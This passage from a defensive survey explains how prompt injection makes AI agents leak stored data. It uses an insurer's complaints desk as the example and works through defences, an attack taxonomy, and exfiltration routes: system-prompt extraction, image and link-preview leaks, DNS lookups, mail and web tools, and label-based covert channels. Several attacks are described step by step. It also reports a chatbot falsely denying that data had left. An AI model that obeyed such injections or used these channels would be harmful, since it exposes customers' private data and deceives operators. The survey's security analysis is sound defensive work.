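- **A list of permitted destinations.** Software blocks anything the agent tries to send elsewhere, whatever it contains. At the insurer, this would not stop the agent from putting another customer's data in a reply to the complainant, because the complainant is a legitimate recipient.
- **Separate planning and reading.** One model chooses the action without seeing the page, and another reads the page without having the secret. The agent still produced an adequate summary in nine of ten clean runs. At a complaints desk the action depends on what the complaint says, so the reading model would have to pass on something, perhaps only a label.
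- **A broader confidentiality rule.** The rule listed ways of disclosing the canary and prohibited passing it on "in any form". Without those three words, the leak rate was 48.8%, so this defence depends on fragile wording.

Neither marking the page as untrusted input nor using SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, stopped the leaks. The leak rates were 38.8% and 32.5% respectively, compared with 21.2% for the undefended model. Each figure comes from a single run, so the results do not establish that the defences made things worse.

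The study only partly resembles the insurer's desk. The attack came through a web page, and the secret was already in the context. Past complaints used as examples are also already in the context, but an agent would have to fetch customer records first, and a single-step test can't measure that. The models are also old or small by current standards. When Rahman and Kim tried some of the same attacks on the ChatGPT product, none of 48 attempts succeeded, and they could not determine why. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to a current product, but they are good evidence that a model can resist obvious attacks and still be vulnerable to disguised ones.

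### Nine dimensions of an attack

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classify injections along nine dimensions, with two categories in each. They consider the task and the system as well as the hostile text, so the same sentence can belong to different categories in different systems. Applied to the complaints desk, the dimensions look like this:

| Dimension | Categories | Example at the insurer |
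|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted | A new complaint, or an old one that the system trusts as an example |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several | The text field alone, or the field and a PDF together |
| Visibility | Visible or hidden | Ordinary text, or white text on a white page |
| Interpretability | Direct or after decoding | Plain English, or an encoded message |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | Every time, or only if a certain customer's name appears |
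| Agent state | Unchanged or changed | One decision, or a rule saved in memory |
| Topic | Off-topic or on-topic | An unrelated advertisement, or the complaint's own priority |
| Intended effect | Different actions, or only different content | An extra database search, or extra text in a planned reply |
| Original task | Disrupted or preserved | A lost complaint, or one that reaches the right queue |

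Someone stealing data benefits if the system still performs its original task, because staff have little reason to investigate a complaint that arrives in home claims as usual.

Chang and colleagues examined nine standard benchmarks and found that 19 of the 144 possible pairs of categories appeared in none of them. To test whether such gaps matter, they generated new versions of 40 existing test cases that GPT-5.6-Luna had resisted completely. The new attacks were conditional and on-topic, and aimed to change only the content of the agent's actions. Seven of the 40 succeeded (17.5%).

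The classification doesn't distinguish between text and images, though Chang and colleagues suggest that researchers could add that distinction. It also doesn't cover exact wording, so Rahman and Kim's five paraphrases would probably all receive the same nine labels, even though their success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. An operator can use the dimensions to find kinds of attack that its tests have missed, but would need to try several wordings of each.

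## Which stored data a sorting model can be made to reveal

An injected instruction can expose only what the model holds or can fetch. *Stored data* means any of this information that the submitter is not entitled to see. At the insurer, the operator's instructions and the past complaints used as examples are the easiest to reach because they are in the same context as the new complaint. Retrieved documents enter the context only if a search selects them, and customer records only if the model calls a tool. Passwords and access keys belong to the surrounding software, which the model normally cannot read. Complaints that the operator used to train the model are the hardest to reach, though they may leave traces in its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

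### Operator instructions and routing rules

The operator usually writes the instructions in a *system prompt*, the text under the system tag. The model needs the queue descriptions to choose a queue, so they are already in its input. To steal them, an attacker only has to make the model repeat them.

Most of this text is harmless, but some rules are sensitive. If the insurer sent every claim above €20,000 to its fraud team, a dishonest customer who knew the rule could claim €19,900. Leaked instructions can also help with later attacks. *CONTROLNET* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who first extract the system prompt and then use it to refine their requests for stored documents.

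Developers sometimes put passwords or access keys in the system prompt too. OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance, warns against this and advises developers not to treat the prompt as secret. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested how well models protect such secrets. Their audit, called Nevan, covered 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. Each model received a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it. The attacker, an AI agent steered by a human researcher, could switch languages and react to refusals. An attack counted as successful only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

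The agent obtained the code from 296 of the 363 models (82%). It failed on 50, and the researchers discarded the other 17 because they were unavailable or could not hold a text conversation. The agent therefore succeeded on 86% of the models the researchers could test.

Simple requests were often enough. The agent got the code from 116 models by asking for a French translation of the instructions, and from 67 more by asking for a simpler English version that kept the code. The agent tried French first and dropped each model once it had leaked the code, so these counts don't show that French works best.

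GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were among the models that did not leak data, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did. After the easier methods stopped working, about 2,700 further conversations produced only one more leak. An operator can therefore reduce the risk by choosing a more resistant model, but a better attack might still succeed.

The audit is weaker evidence of how often a complaints desk would leak data. The agent read every reply and could keep trying, whereas a complainant may not see the model's output at all. A model counted as vulnerable if it leaked once, so the 82% is not a leak rate per attempt. The code was also meaningless, and a model might be less likely to reveal a customer's bank details.

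### What a refusal can reveal

A model can reveal part of a secret by refusing to repeat it. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues asked three models to repeat lists of random three-character strings, with 20 trials for each version of the list. All three models repeated the list in every trial when it contained no part of the secret code. The researchers then added the code's first three characters, either with the correct capital letter or in lower case.

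| Model | Refusals without the fragment | Refusals with the correct fragment | Refusals with the fragment in lower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

MiMo was one of the 50 models that never revealed the whole code, but it sometimes explained that one item overlapped with confidential information. A model can therefore pass the main test and still confirm a correct guess.

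The researchers already knew the fragment and did not reconstruct the code this way. Guessing a random code would take many attempts, since there are 238,328 possible strings of three letters or digits, but a customer's name is much easier to guess. If a model refused to repeat one name in a list, an attacker might conclude that this person had complained, though the study did not test names.

### Past complaints used as examples

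The operator's examples are also in the model's context, so the attacker only has to make the model copy them. A fixed set of examples exposes the same few customers each time. If the system instead picks the past complaints most similar to each new submission, different submissions can expose different customers, and a persistent attacker could extract much of the archive.

An attacker can also use *membership inference*, which means finding out whether a particular piece of data is in a set, without reading any of the examples. Suppose a landlord suspects that a tenant has complained to the insurer about damp, and knows roughly what the tenant wrote. The landlord submits similar text and looks for signs that the original is among the model's examples. If the test works, the landlord learns that the tenant complained, which the tenant may have wanted to keep private.

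This is possible because models tend to respond more confidently to text they have already seen. The attacker in *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (2024) could see the probability that a classifier gave to each label. The insurer's form doesn't show these probabilities, but *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) describes attacks that need only the text a model returns.

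In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) developed two attacks on systems that select examples by search. Both attacks use opening portions of the suspected text. The first uses a separate model to estimate how predictable the text is to the target model, because the attacker cannot measure this directly. The second calculates a weighted average and needs no separate model. Both remained fairly effective when the attacker had only a paraphrase, and in many cases they outperformed three earlier attacks.

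The paraphrase result matters for the landlord, who is unlikely to have the tenant's exact words. However, the systems in this study answered questions about documents, and an answer gives an attacker more to analyse than the queue name a sorting model returns.

Examples can improve sorting without identifying anyone. The insurer could replace the tenant's complaint with one about an invented customer with the same problem. Privacy-preserving methods can also generate such examples, with some loss of accuracy.

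### Retrieved documents

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, software searches a collection for passages related to a message and adds them to the model's context. The insurer's system might retrieve policy wordings, internal procedures or earlier correspondence. Because the complaint serves as the search query, an attacker who writes one has some control over which passages the system retrieves, but must still make the model copy them into its output.

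In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether ten openly available models would reveal text retrieved for them. They built a collection of 1,165 recent Wikipedia articles and sent questions that included a request to copy the text above. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap between the model's output and the retrieved text ranged from 46 to 99. In the Llama 2 family, the score rose from 80 for the smallest model to 90 for the largest.

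They found that the request worked best near the beginning or end of the context, which matters to the insurer because a complaint normally comes last. They also found that telling a model not to repeat anything from the context reduced the share of text recovered only from 89% to 88%.

Qi and colleagues also attacked 25 customised versions of ChatGPT, and all of them leaked retrieved text within two queries. With 100 queries, the researchers recovered about 42% of a 77,000-word novel but only 3% of the 1.57-million-word Wikipedia collection. These percentages understate the risk to a large collection, because 3% of the Wikipedia text is about 50,000 words, compared with 32,000 from the novel.

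Those products date from March 2024, so the success rates may not apply to current ones. The weakness also varied between models. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) found that injection almost never worked on Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, and attributed the differences between models to how well they follow instructions. A model that follows instructions less well might resist these requests, but it could also be worse at applying the operator's sorting rules.

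*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple requests for retrieved text still worked on more recent models. The attack asks the model to repeat the documents word for word in a numbered list, so that a program can separate them. The attacker doesn't need to know the operator's instructions. Matching the request to the system's format could improve it, but the attacker would first have to steal the system prompt.

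Sorting rarely requires this much text. A short guide to which products belong in which queue would often be enough, and the operator could put it in the instructions. Earlier correspondence might help the system sort a complaint that refers to a previous case, but it would need only that customer's letters.

### Customer records and the limits of access rules

The operator gives the model access to customer records through a search tool. To steal a record, an attacker has to make the model run a search its task doesn't require and then get the result out. The ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's agent targeted this kind of data.

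One precaution is to limit each search to data that the person making the request is allowed to see. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a doctor asks a hospital chatbot about the hospital's revenue. The system should give the doctor patient information but withhold financial documents. Under this rule, a search triggered by a stranger's complaint to the insurer would return nothing private.

This protection can fail when someone with wider access later uses a system that reads the complaint. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents. An *orchestrator* received requests from staff and divided the work between an agent that searched a database and one that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private table containing employees' social security numbers. The search agent could open the private table only when a privileged user made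 the request.

The attacker could not open the private table, but could plant text in the public one. The attack then worked as follows:

1. A privileged user asked an ordinary question, such as which department Mark worked in.
2. The search agent looked in the public table and read the attacker's text.
3. The agent followed the injected instruction and fetched the social security numbers, which the user was allowed to see.
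4. It passed them to the orchestrator with a message that someone had to email them to a certain address.
5. The orchestrator told the email agent to send them.

The access rule worked as designed, because the request came from a privileged user. It controlled who could open the private table but not what happened to the numbers afterwards. The email agent had no restriction on sending them to a stranger. Protecting the whole chain would require a restriction that stays with the data as it moves between agents.

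Naik and colleagues tested five models with ten attack texts. When the attacker did not know the structure of the database, GPT-4.1-mini leaked data in about one in seven requests on the two smaller databases. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in one in 14 to 20 requests, and GPT-4.1 in one in 34 to 56. o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 leaked nothing in 1,500 trials each.

The system still leaked once in every 6 to 16 requests when a resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents. The search agent had rephrased the injected instruction, so the orchestrator no longer recognized it as suspicious. Sonnet 4 was also less resistant when the attacker wanted the numbers copied into the public table instead of emailed. In a version with only an orchestrator and a search agent, it leaked once in every 78 to 500 requests.

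Even the lowest of these rates would matter in a busy organisation. If 100 employees each made one request a day, and every request made the agent read the planted text, as in the experiment, a rate of one in 500 would produce an average of one leak every five days. The models are now old, so current systems may do better, but the experiment still shows how an access rule can work correctly and yet fail to stop a leak.

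The paper suggests that an attacker could plant the text by submitting a customer complaint that the company's software saves to a database. The insurer could therefore be vulnerable later even if its sorting model only outputs labels and has no access to records. A manager might ask a separate assistant to summarise the month's complaints, and that assistant would read the hostile text with the manager's access rights.

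Customer records can help with sorting when a complaint gives a policy number but not the type of insurance. A tool that takes the number and returns only "home" or "motor" would supply the missing type. The model does not need the customer's address, bank details or claims history to sort the complaint.

### Passwords and access keys

The insurer's software needs credentials to open its database and send email. Developers normally keep them in configuration files or in settings that the running program can read. If the model can only request a search, the software can add the password itself without passing it to the model. An attacker would then need to find another tool that reads files or runs commands. But if a developer has pasted the password into the system prompt, the attacker only needs the kind of request that worked in the Nevan audit.

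The model does not need any of these credentials to choose a queue. Leaking one could be worse than leaking a single complaint, because an attacker with a working database key may be able to search the records without going through the model.

### Training data in a fine-tuned model

An operator can also *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on the operator's own data. The insurer could use thousands of past complaints as inputs, with the correct queue for each as the desired output. The model might memorise some of the personal details in the complaints, even though it learns to produce only queue names.

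Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. One of their tasks used about 30,000 synthetic financial texts with 52 possible labels. They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters, gave it the 50 tokens before a person's name, and checked whether it continued with the right name.

In this task, fine-tuning raised sorting accuracy from 12% to 87% and added little measurable leakage. The fine-tuned model produced the correct name 3,601 times, but the original model had already done so 3,402 times, presumably by guessing from the surrounding text. The number of different names fell slightly, from 1,758 to 1,720.

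The result was less reassuring for a model trained on real hospital reports to write follow-up plans. When the researchers also supplied the first letter of each name, the number of correct completions rose from 25 to 91. The correct completions covered only 15 different names both before and after training. Larger models did not consistently leak more after fine-tuning, and the researchers tested none above 12 billion parameters.

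This attack would be difficult for an outside submitter because it requires part of the original complaint and a model that continues the text freely, and the insurer's software discards any output except a valid label. However, Szep and colleagues found that more elaborate attacks could extract somewhat more, so their figures are closer to a minimum than a maximum.

Fine-tuning can also bring back data from earlier training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT and recovered passages from *New York Times* articles. The passages came from OpenAI's original training data, not the fine-tuning data. A complainant can't use this method because they can't retrain the insurer's model. But the experiment suggests that the insurer couldn't reliably erase old complaints from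 a model by training it further on newer ones.

The model may need many examples to learn the queues, but it probably doesn't need customers' names. Removing names is much easier before training than afterwards, when the operator may have to retrain the original model.

### What the insurer could remove

The table lists what the insurer's desk might hold if the operator had used every option above. "Yes" means the operator could remove the data without changing any routing decision. "Probably" means the data should not affect the choice of queue or priority, but the operator would need to check.

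| Store | Data | Removable? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Descriptions of the 16 queues and 4 priority levels | No |
| Instructions | The €20,000 fraud rule | Yes, if ordinary software applies the rule after the model has answered |
| Past complaints | The problem described and the correct label | No, unless invented examples work equally well |
| Past complaints | Names, addresses and policy numbers | Probably |
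| Retrieved documents | A guide to products and queues | No |
| Retrieved documents | Other customers' correspondence | Probably |
| Customer records | Type of insurance | No, if complaints often omit it |
| Customer records | Bank details, address and claims history | Probably |
| Running software | Database password and email key | Yes, from anything the model can read |
| Fine-tuned weights | Traces of customers' names | Probably, by retraining without them |

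The "probably" entries need testing because even irrelevant text can influence a model's answer. The operator could sort several thousand old complaints with and without the data and compare the results. It should also sort the same complaints twice without changing anything, since some models give different answers on repeated runs. If removing the data changes no more decisions than running the model again, the operator has little reason to keep giving the model access to it.

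## How the data travels back through replies, links and tool calls

Suppose an injected instruction makes the insurer's model copy another customer's bank details into its answer. If the software discards the answer because it isn't a valid label, the complainant learns nothing. The details leak only through an *output channel*, which is anything the attacker can observe that depends on what the model did.

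Some published leak figures include data that never reaches the attacker. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested groups of agents that pass work to one another in healthcare, finance, legal and corporate settings. Private data that the task did not require appeared in messages between agents in 68.8% of runs, but in the final output in only 27.2%. An attacker who submits a complaint can't read messages between agents, so the higher figure is a poor guide to what they would receive. It does show that private data can build up in places that a later mistake might expose.

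Labels and response times are output channels too, though each one reveals very little. The channels below can carry sentences or whole records.

### Replies and case fields

If the insurer's agent writes to customers, the model includes the stolen details in its reply, the operator's software puts the reply into an email, and the mail server delivers it to the address on the form. An email can hold a complete customer record. The delivery looks normal because the complainant is expecting a reply.

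An operator can keep data from leaking through replies by sending every complainant the same fixed wording. But the model may also fill in parts of the case file, such as a summary or a policy number. If complainants can follow their case on a web page, they will see whatever the visible fields contain. A comment on the case can expose data in the same way if the software marks it as visible to the customer.

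*Exploiting LLM Write Primitives*, from the security company Praetorian, describes how one of its testers used form fields to get around fixed replies. An assistant for administrators matched each request to a task, such as adding a user, then filled in the form and returned a standard message. The tester asked it to add a user and to enter the opening of its system prompt, in encoded form, as the email address. The chat showed the standard message, but the email field contained the encoded text. Each request yielded about 100 characters, so the tester repeated it with later starting points until they had the whole prompt. Every task that filled in a form had the same weakness.

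The fixed messages kept secrets out of the chat, but the developers had restricted only one of the places where the model could write. Before calling a system's output "locked down", an operator needs to list every value the model can set, including search terms, file names and database entries, and find out who can read each one.

This assistant was an easier target than a complaints desk. The tester typed directly to the assistant, could see the form, and obtained the operator's instructions rather than customer records. At the insurer, extracting 3,000 characters at the same rate would take 30 complaints, and the method would work only if complainants could see the field.

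Praetorian recommends checking that each value has the right form, so that an email field accepts only email addresses. The insurer could also reject any policy number or address that doesn't appear in the complaint, since the model is only meant to copy these details. Software can't check a free-text summary this way, so it is safer to keep summaries off any page that complainants can open.

### Images, links and previews

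Even an internal case note can leak data if an employee opens it in a program that loads images from the internet. Many programs display Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, in which a writer can include an image by giving its web address. The leak then happens in four steps:

1. The injected instruction makes the model write the address of an image on the attacker's server, with the stolen data at the end of the address.
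2. The operator's software saves the model's text in the case file.
3. An employee opens the case.
4. The employee's browser requests the image, and the attacker's server records the full address, including the data.

When data leaves through an image, the model needs no internet access and the employee doesn't have to click anything. *Bing Chat*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains an early example from 2023. The employee may not notice the image, since it can be a single pixel, as in an attack that the security company PromptArmor documented. Rehberger lists eleven products in which he found this flaw, including ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot Chat, and considers it one of the most common in language-model software.

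An ordinary link can carry the same data, but someone has to click it before the browser sends it. Link previews remove the need for a click, because Slack, Telegram and similar chat programs fetch a linked page to show its title or picture under the message. According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, this makes the same kind of network request as a click. If the insurer's software posted urgent complaints to a staff channel on Slack, the preview could send the data out as soon as the message appeared.

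A server log in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* shows that the preview request comes from Slack's own link-expanding program. Only a normal message to Slack would therefore pass through the insurer's firewall. Slack previews links by default, but developers can turn this off with two settings in the messages their software posts.

Limiting an agent to internal recipients does not close these channels. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that these emails could contain external images, which leaked data when the user opened the message. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a similar leak through Teams messages. The image addresses contained download links that already included permission to open the files,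 so a few hundred characters could give an attacker an entire document.

### Name lookups

Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the numerical address for the site's name through the *domain name system* (DNS), which forwards the query until it reaches a server that the name's owner controls. An attacker who owns a name can get an agent to look up a longer version of it with stolen data added at the front, so the attacker's server receives the data as part of the query. A firewall that blocks the connection to the website doesn't help if the lookup has already gone out.

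The security company BeyondTrust (2026) demonstrated this on an Amazon service that runs code for AI agents, in a setting Amazon had advertised as completely isolated. When the researchers tried to contact their own server, the connection failed but the lookup arrived. They placed the hostile instructions in a CSV file, a spreadsheet format that a customer could attach to a complaint. Each part of a domain name can hold at most 63 characters, so they spread longer data over many lookups. They recovered whole files of invented customer data, which the service had permission to read. Amazon initially changed only its documentation, but closed the channel in April 2026.

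ChatGPT's environment for running code had a similar weakness until February 2026. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a customised version of ChatGPT sent out a patient's name and medical assessment with no warning to the user. According to the researchers, the model treated the environment as unable to send data out, so it did not identify the transfer. When they asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not, so an operator can't rely on the model to report a leak.

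DNS lookups are easy to overlook because they happen before other controls act, or as a side effect of commands that seem harmless. Claude Code used to run some network-testing commands without asking for approval, and Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* shows how one of them could send out a secret key. Anthropic fixed this in June 2025. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* reports a separate flaw in the environment where Claude runs code, which Anthropic had fixed by December 2025. A later release reintroduced the flaw, and Zenity found it again in May 2026, so operators need to retest lookups after updates.

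The insurer's label-only model has no tools, so it cannot start a lookup, but an agent that runs code to analyse customers' spreadsheets might be able to.

### Tools that send mail

When an agent has an email tool, the model supplies the recipient, subject and text, and the mail server sends the message. Unlike an automatic reply, the email can go to any address the attacker chooses, unless the operator restricts the recipients.

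*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest that tested attacks through tool calls. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and could not see its output. To succeed, an email had to get past the defences and make the assistant call its mail tool with the right recipient and content. The 839 participants submitted 208,095 different attacks. About 29,000 triggered the tool, and about 3,000 of these also evaded the defences.

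Only the hardest of the four levels required the assistant to send private data, a profit forecast from someone else's email, while the others required a fixed word, so these totals do not count stolen records. Participants also learned which steps each attempt had completed, which a complainant would not. Newer models were harder to attack. Of 500 new attacks that the researchers generated from patterns in successful ones, 90 still worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

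### Web requests and Silent Egress

A tool that fetches web pages can also send data. The model supplies a web address with the data in it, the operator's server requests that address, and the attacker reads the data in the log of the server that receives the request. The model can then write a normal reply.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured such leaks by recording requests to a server they controlled instead of searching the agent's replies for secrets. Their agent used Qwen2.5 7B, a small openly available model, and had a secret in its context. The user always asked for a summary of a web page, which the software fetched automatically. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to that server. The researchers varied the position of the instruction, the route to the page, and whether the secret was sent whole or in four pieces.

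The agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%), and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the reply showed no sign of the leak. Checking only the replies would therefore have found about 21 successful attacks, or 4% of all runs.

The 88.1% includes any request to the collection address, even one without the secret. When the agent was told to send the secret whole, its first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of runs. When it was told to split the secret into four pieces, the figure was 26.3%. The paper reports a lower figure, 15.8%, for the first three requests. This can't be right under the paper's own definition, because a leak in the first request also counts as a leak in the first three. The results for split secrets are therefore less reliable.

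Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up favoured the attacker. The operator's instructions were minimal, and the secret was already in the context. They tested only one model and did not test name lookups. The success rate is a poor estimate of how often such an attack would work against a complaints desk, but the difference between the replies and the traffic matters for anyone testing an agent with web access.

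An insurer that plants canaries should look for them in outgoing requests as well as in replies. Monitoring its own network would still miss link previews, because the chat company's computers make those requests. A more complete test would use a receiving server that the testers control, as this study did.

### A complete leak from ChatGPT

Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, tested whether an attacker who controlled only a web page could extract personal data from a working commercial chatbot. They used a synthetic birth date, which they assumed would be in the chatbot's memory. A user asked ChatGPT to summarise a page containing hidden instructions. These directed it to another page, with text designed to overcome its refusal to disclose personal data. ChatGPT then requested a web address that included the birth date. The researchers'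 server logged the date five seconds after ChatGPT opened the original page.

In a separate experiment, they measured how often the injection itself worked. Their method presents the user's request and the start of the page as a finished example, so that the attacker's task appears to come next. It succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts (72%), compared with 4 of 136 (3%) for text that merely claimed the original task was complete.

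The 72% rate is for the injection alone, not the leak, and was measured on ChatGPT 5.3. The complete leak was demonstrated on ChatGPT 5.2, with no reported success rate. All the prompts were in Korean, and small changes in tone affected the results.

The attacker also had to predict the user's request. This could be easier at a complaints desk, where the operator's instructions are the same for every message, but an outsider would still have to guess or obtain them. The attack would fail at its last step if the desk had no tool for requesting web pages.

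### Channels at the complaints desk

The table compares these channels at the insurer, with rough estimates of their capacities. For comparison, a customer's name, address and bank account number might take up 200 characters.

| Channel | What sends the data | Who sees it | Rough capacity | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reply | Mail server | The complainant | Whole records | Fixed wording with nothing written by the model |
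| Case field or comment | Web server for the case page | The complainant | About 100 characters in a short field, whole records in a comment | Hiding everything the model writes from the complainant |
| Image | Employee's browser or mail program | The owner of the image server | Up to a few thousand characters per address | Showing the model's output as plain text and blocking outside images |
| Link | Employee's browser, after a click | The owner of the linked site | Up to a few thousand characters per address | Removing links from the model's output |
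| Link preview | Chat company's server | The owner of the linked site | Up to a few thousand characters per address | Turning off previews for messages the software posts |
| Name lookup | DNS servers | The owner of the name | Up to about 200 characters per lookup, with many lookups possible | Blocking lookups of outside names wherever the agent's tools run |
| Mail tool | Mail server | Anyone the model addresses | Whole records and possibly attachments | Removing the tool, or fixing both the recipient and the wording |
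| Web-request tool | Operator's server | The owner of the requested site | A few thousand characters per address, more if the tool can upload files | Removing the tool, or blocking all outside destinations |

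## How much can leak when the attacker sees only a label

In the label-only version of the insurer's desk, an injected instruction can still influence which of the 16 queues and 4 priority levels the model chooses, so the label can carry stored data. Suppose one of the past complaints in the context contains a customer's phone number. The attacker could ask the model to choose motor claims if the last digit is 0, home claims if it is 1, and so on. If the attacker finds out which queue received the new complaint, they know the digit.

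### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied leaks like this long before language models existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to any program except the one that called it. This is hard because almost anything a program does can serve as a signal. For example, some operating systems stop one program from reading a file while another is writing to it. Lampson pointed out that a program can use such a lock to send a yes or a no, since the other program can test whether the file is available. A program can also signal by varying how heavily it uses the machine, which affects the speed of other programs.

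In the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov distinguishes legitimate channels, a program's declared outputs, from *covert channels*, which nobody designed for sending information. The insurer's queue label is a legitimate channel that an attacker can misuse. The time a customer waits for an answer is a covert channel.

Lampson was concerned with programs that might themselves be untrustworthy. The insurer has no reason to distrust its model, but an injected instruction can make the model act against the insurer's interests. Lampson also warned that there is generally no sign when a service leaks confidential data. Staff at the complaints desk who found a complaint about a burst pipe in the motor claims queue would probably assume that the model had made an ordinary mistake.

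### The limit on each submission

*Quantitative information flow* is the study of how much a program's outputs reveal about its secrets. The usual unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely.

Let $S$ be the secret and $Y$ the outcome that the attacker observes after one submission, and suppose the attacker can tell $k$ outcomes apart. The leak is the amount by which $Y$ reduces the attacker's uncertainty about $S$:

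$$I(S;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid S) \le H(Y) \le \log_2 k$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before the attacker sees it, and $H(Y \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the secret. Since $H(Y \mid S)$ cannot be negative, the leak cannot exceed $H(Y)$, which is at most $\log_2 k$ bits, reached when all $k$ outcomes are equally likely.

If each submission has $k$ possible outcomes, the attacker sees one of $k^n$ possible sequences after $n$ submissions, so the total leak is at most $n \log_2 k$ bits. Revising the text after each result does not raise this limit, because the number of possible sequences stays the same. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) states that if each answer reveals at most $b$ bits, the attacker needs at least $H(S)/b$ answers to recover a secret $S$ with entropy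 $H(S)$.

An operator who uses this formula has to count every outcome the attacker can distinguish, including errors. For example, a system with 16 queues has 17 outcomes if invalid answers go to a person and the attacker can see that those cases take longer.

The operator's software also has to enforce the list of labels, because telling the model to give a short answer is not enough. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that extracted prompts from GPT-4, including some that told it to answer with a single character. The attack recovered whole sentences of those prompts because the model could still write them.

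### Extracting a ten-digit number

A random ten-digit number has 10 billion possible values, or 33.2 bits. If the attacker can see which of the 16 queues received each complaint, each complaint reveals at most 4 bits, so the attacker needs at least nine complaints to recover the number. Eight labels can form only about 4.3 billion sequences, too few to give each number its own, while nine can form about 69 billion.

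If the attacker can also see the priority level, each submission has 64 possible outcomes and can reveal up to 6 bits, so the minimum falls to six submissions. With a single yes/no signal, the minimum rises to 34.

The table gives the minimum for this and other secrets, assuming all possible values are equally likely. The last row uses a rough estimate of one bit of information per character of English text.

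| Secret | Size in bits | One yes/no signal | 16 queues | 16 queues and 4 priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a certain tenant complained | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A date of birth within an 80-year range | 14.8 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| A random ten-digit number | 33.2 | 34 | 9 | 6 |
| A complaint of 1,000 characters | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 250 | About 167 |

Copying whole complaints through labels would be very slow, but some of the most sensitive facts take very little data to convey. A landlord who wants to know whether a tenant complained needs only one bit, which a single label can carry.

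A simple method comes close to the minimum of nine submissions for the ten-digit number. The attacker can assign ten of the queues to the digits 0 to 9 and ask for one digit per complaint, which takes ten submissions. To do it in nine, the model would have to convert the number into a code that uses all 16 queues, and it might make arithmetic mistakes.

### When the model obeys only some of the time

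Suppose the model chooses the label the attacker wants 80% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other 15 queues. The most information each submission can reliably carry, called the channel's *capacity*, is then

$$C = \log_2 k - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2(k-1)$$

where $p$ is the chance of the right label and $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures the uncertainty about whether the label is right. With $k = 16$ and $p = 0.8$, this gives $4 - 0.72 - 0.78$, or about 2.5 bits. The attacker now needs at least 14 submissions to recover the ten-digit number reliably. If they sent only nine, all nine labels would be right about 13% of the time.

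Assuming that errors are spread evenly probably underestimates how much the attacker can extract, because when an injection fails, the model is likely to sort the complaint correctly. An attacker who writes about a burst pipe can therefore leave the home claims label out of the code and resend the complaint whenever that label comes back. If every failure produced the correct label, the capacity would be $0.8 \times \log_2 15$, or about 3.1 bits, and the minimum would be 11 submissions. The simple method of sending one digit per complaint would take 12 or 13 on average.

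### Limits on leakage are not predictions

These figures are upper limits on what labels could reveal and don't measure how likely an attack is to work. An attack can work only if the secret is in the context, the model follows the injected instruction and applies the code correctly, and the attacker can find out the label. If the model always ignored the injection, nothing would leak, regardless of the number of queues.

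The secret also has to be in the model's context for every submission. If the desk picks the past complaints most similar to each new one, the phone number might be included for the first submission and missing for the second. The attacker could keep most of the wording the same so that the system picks the same past complaint again, but staff would be more likely to notice ten nearly identical complaints.

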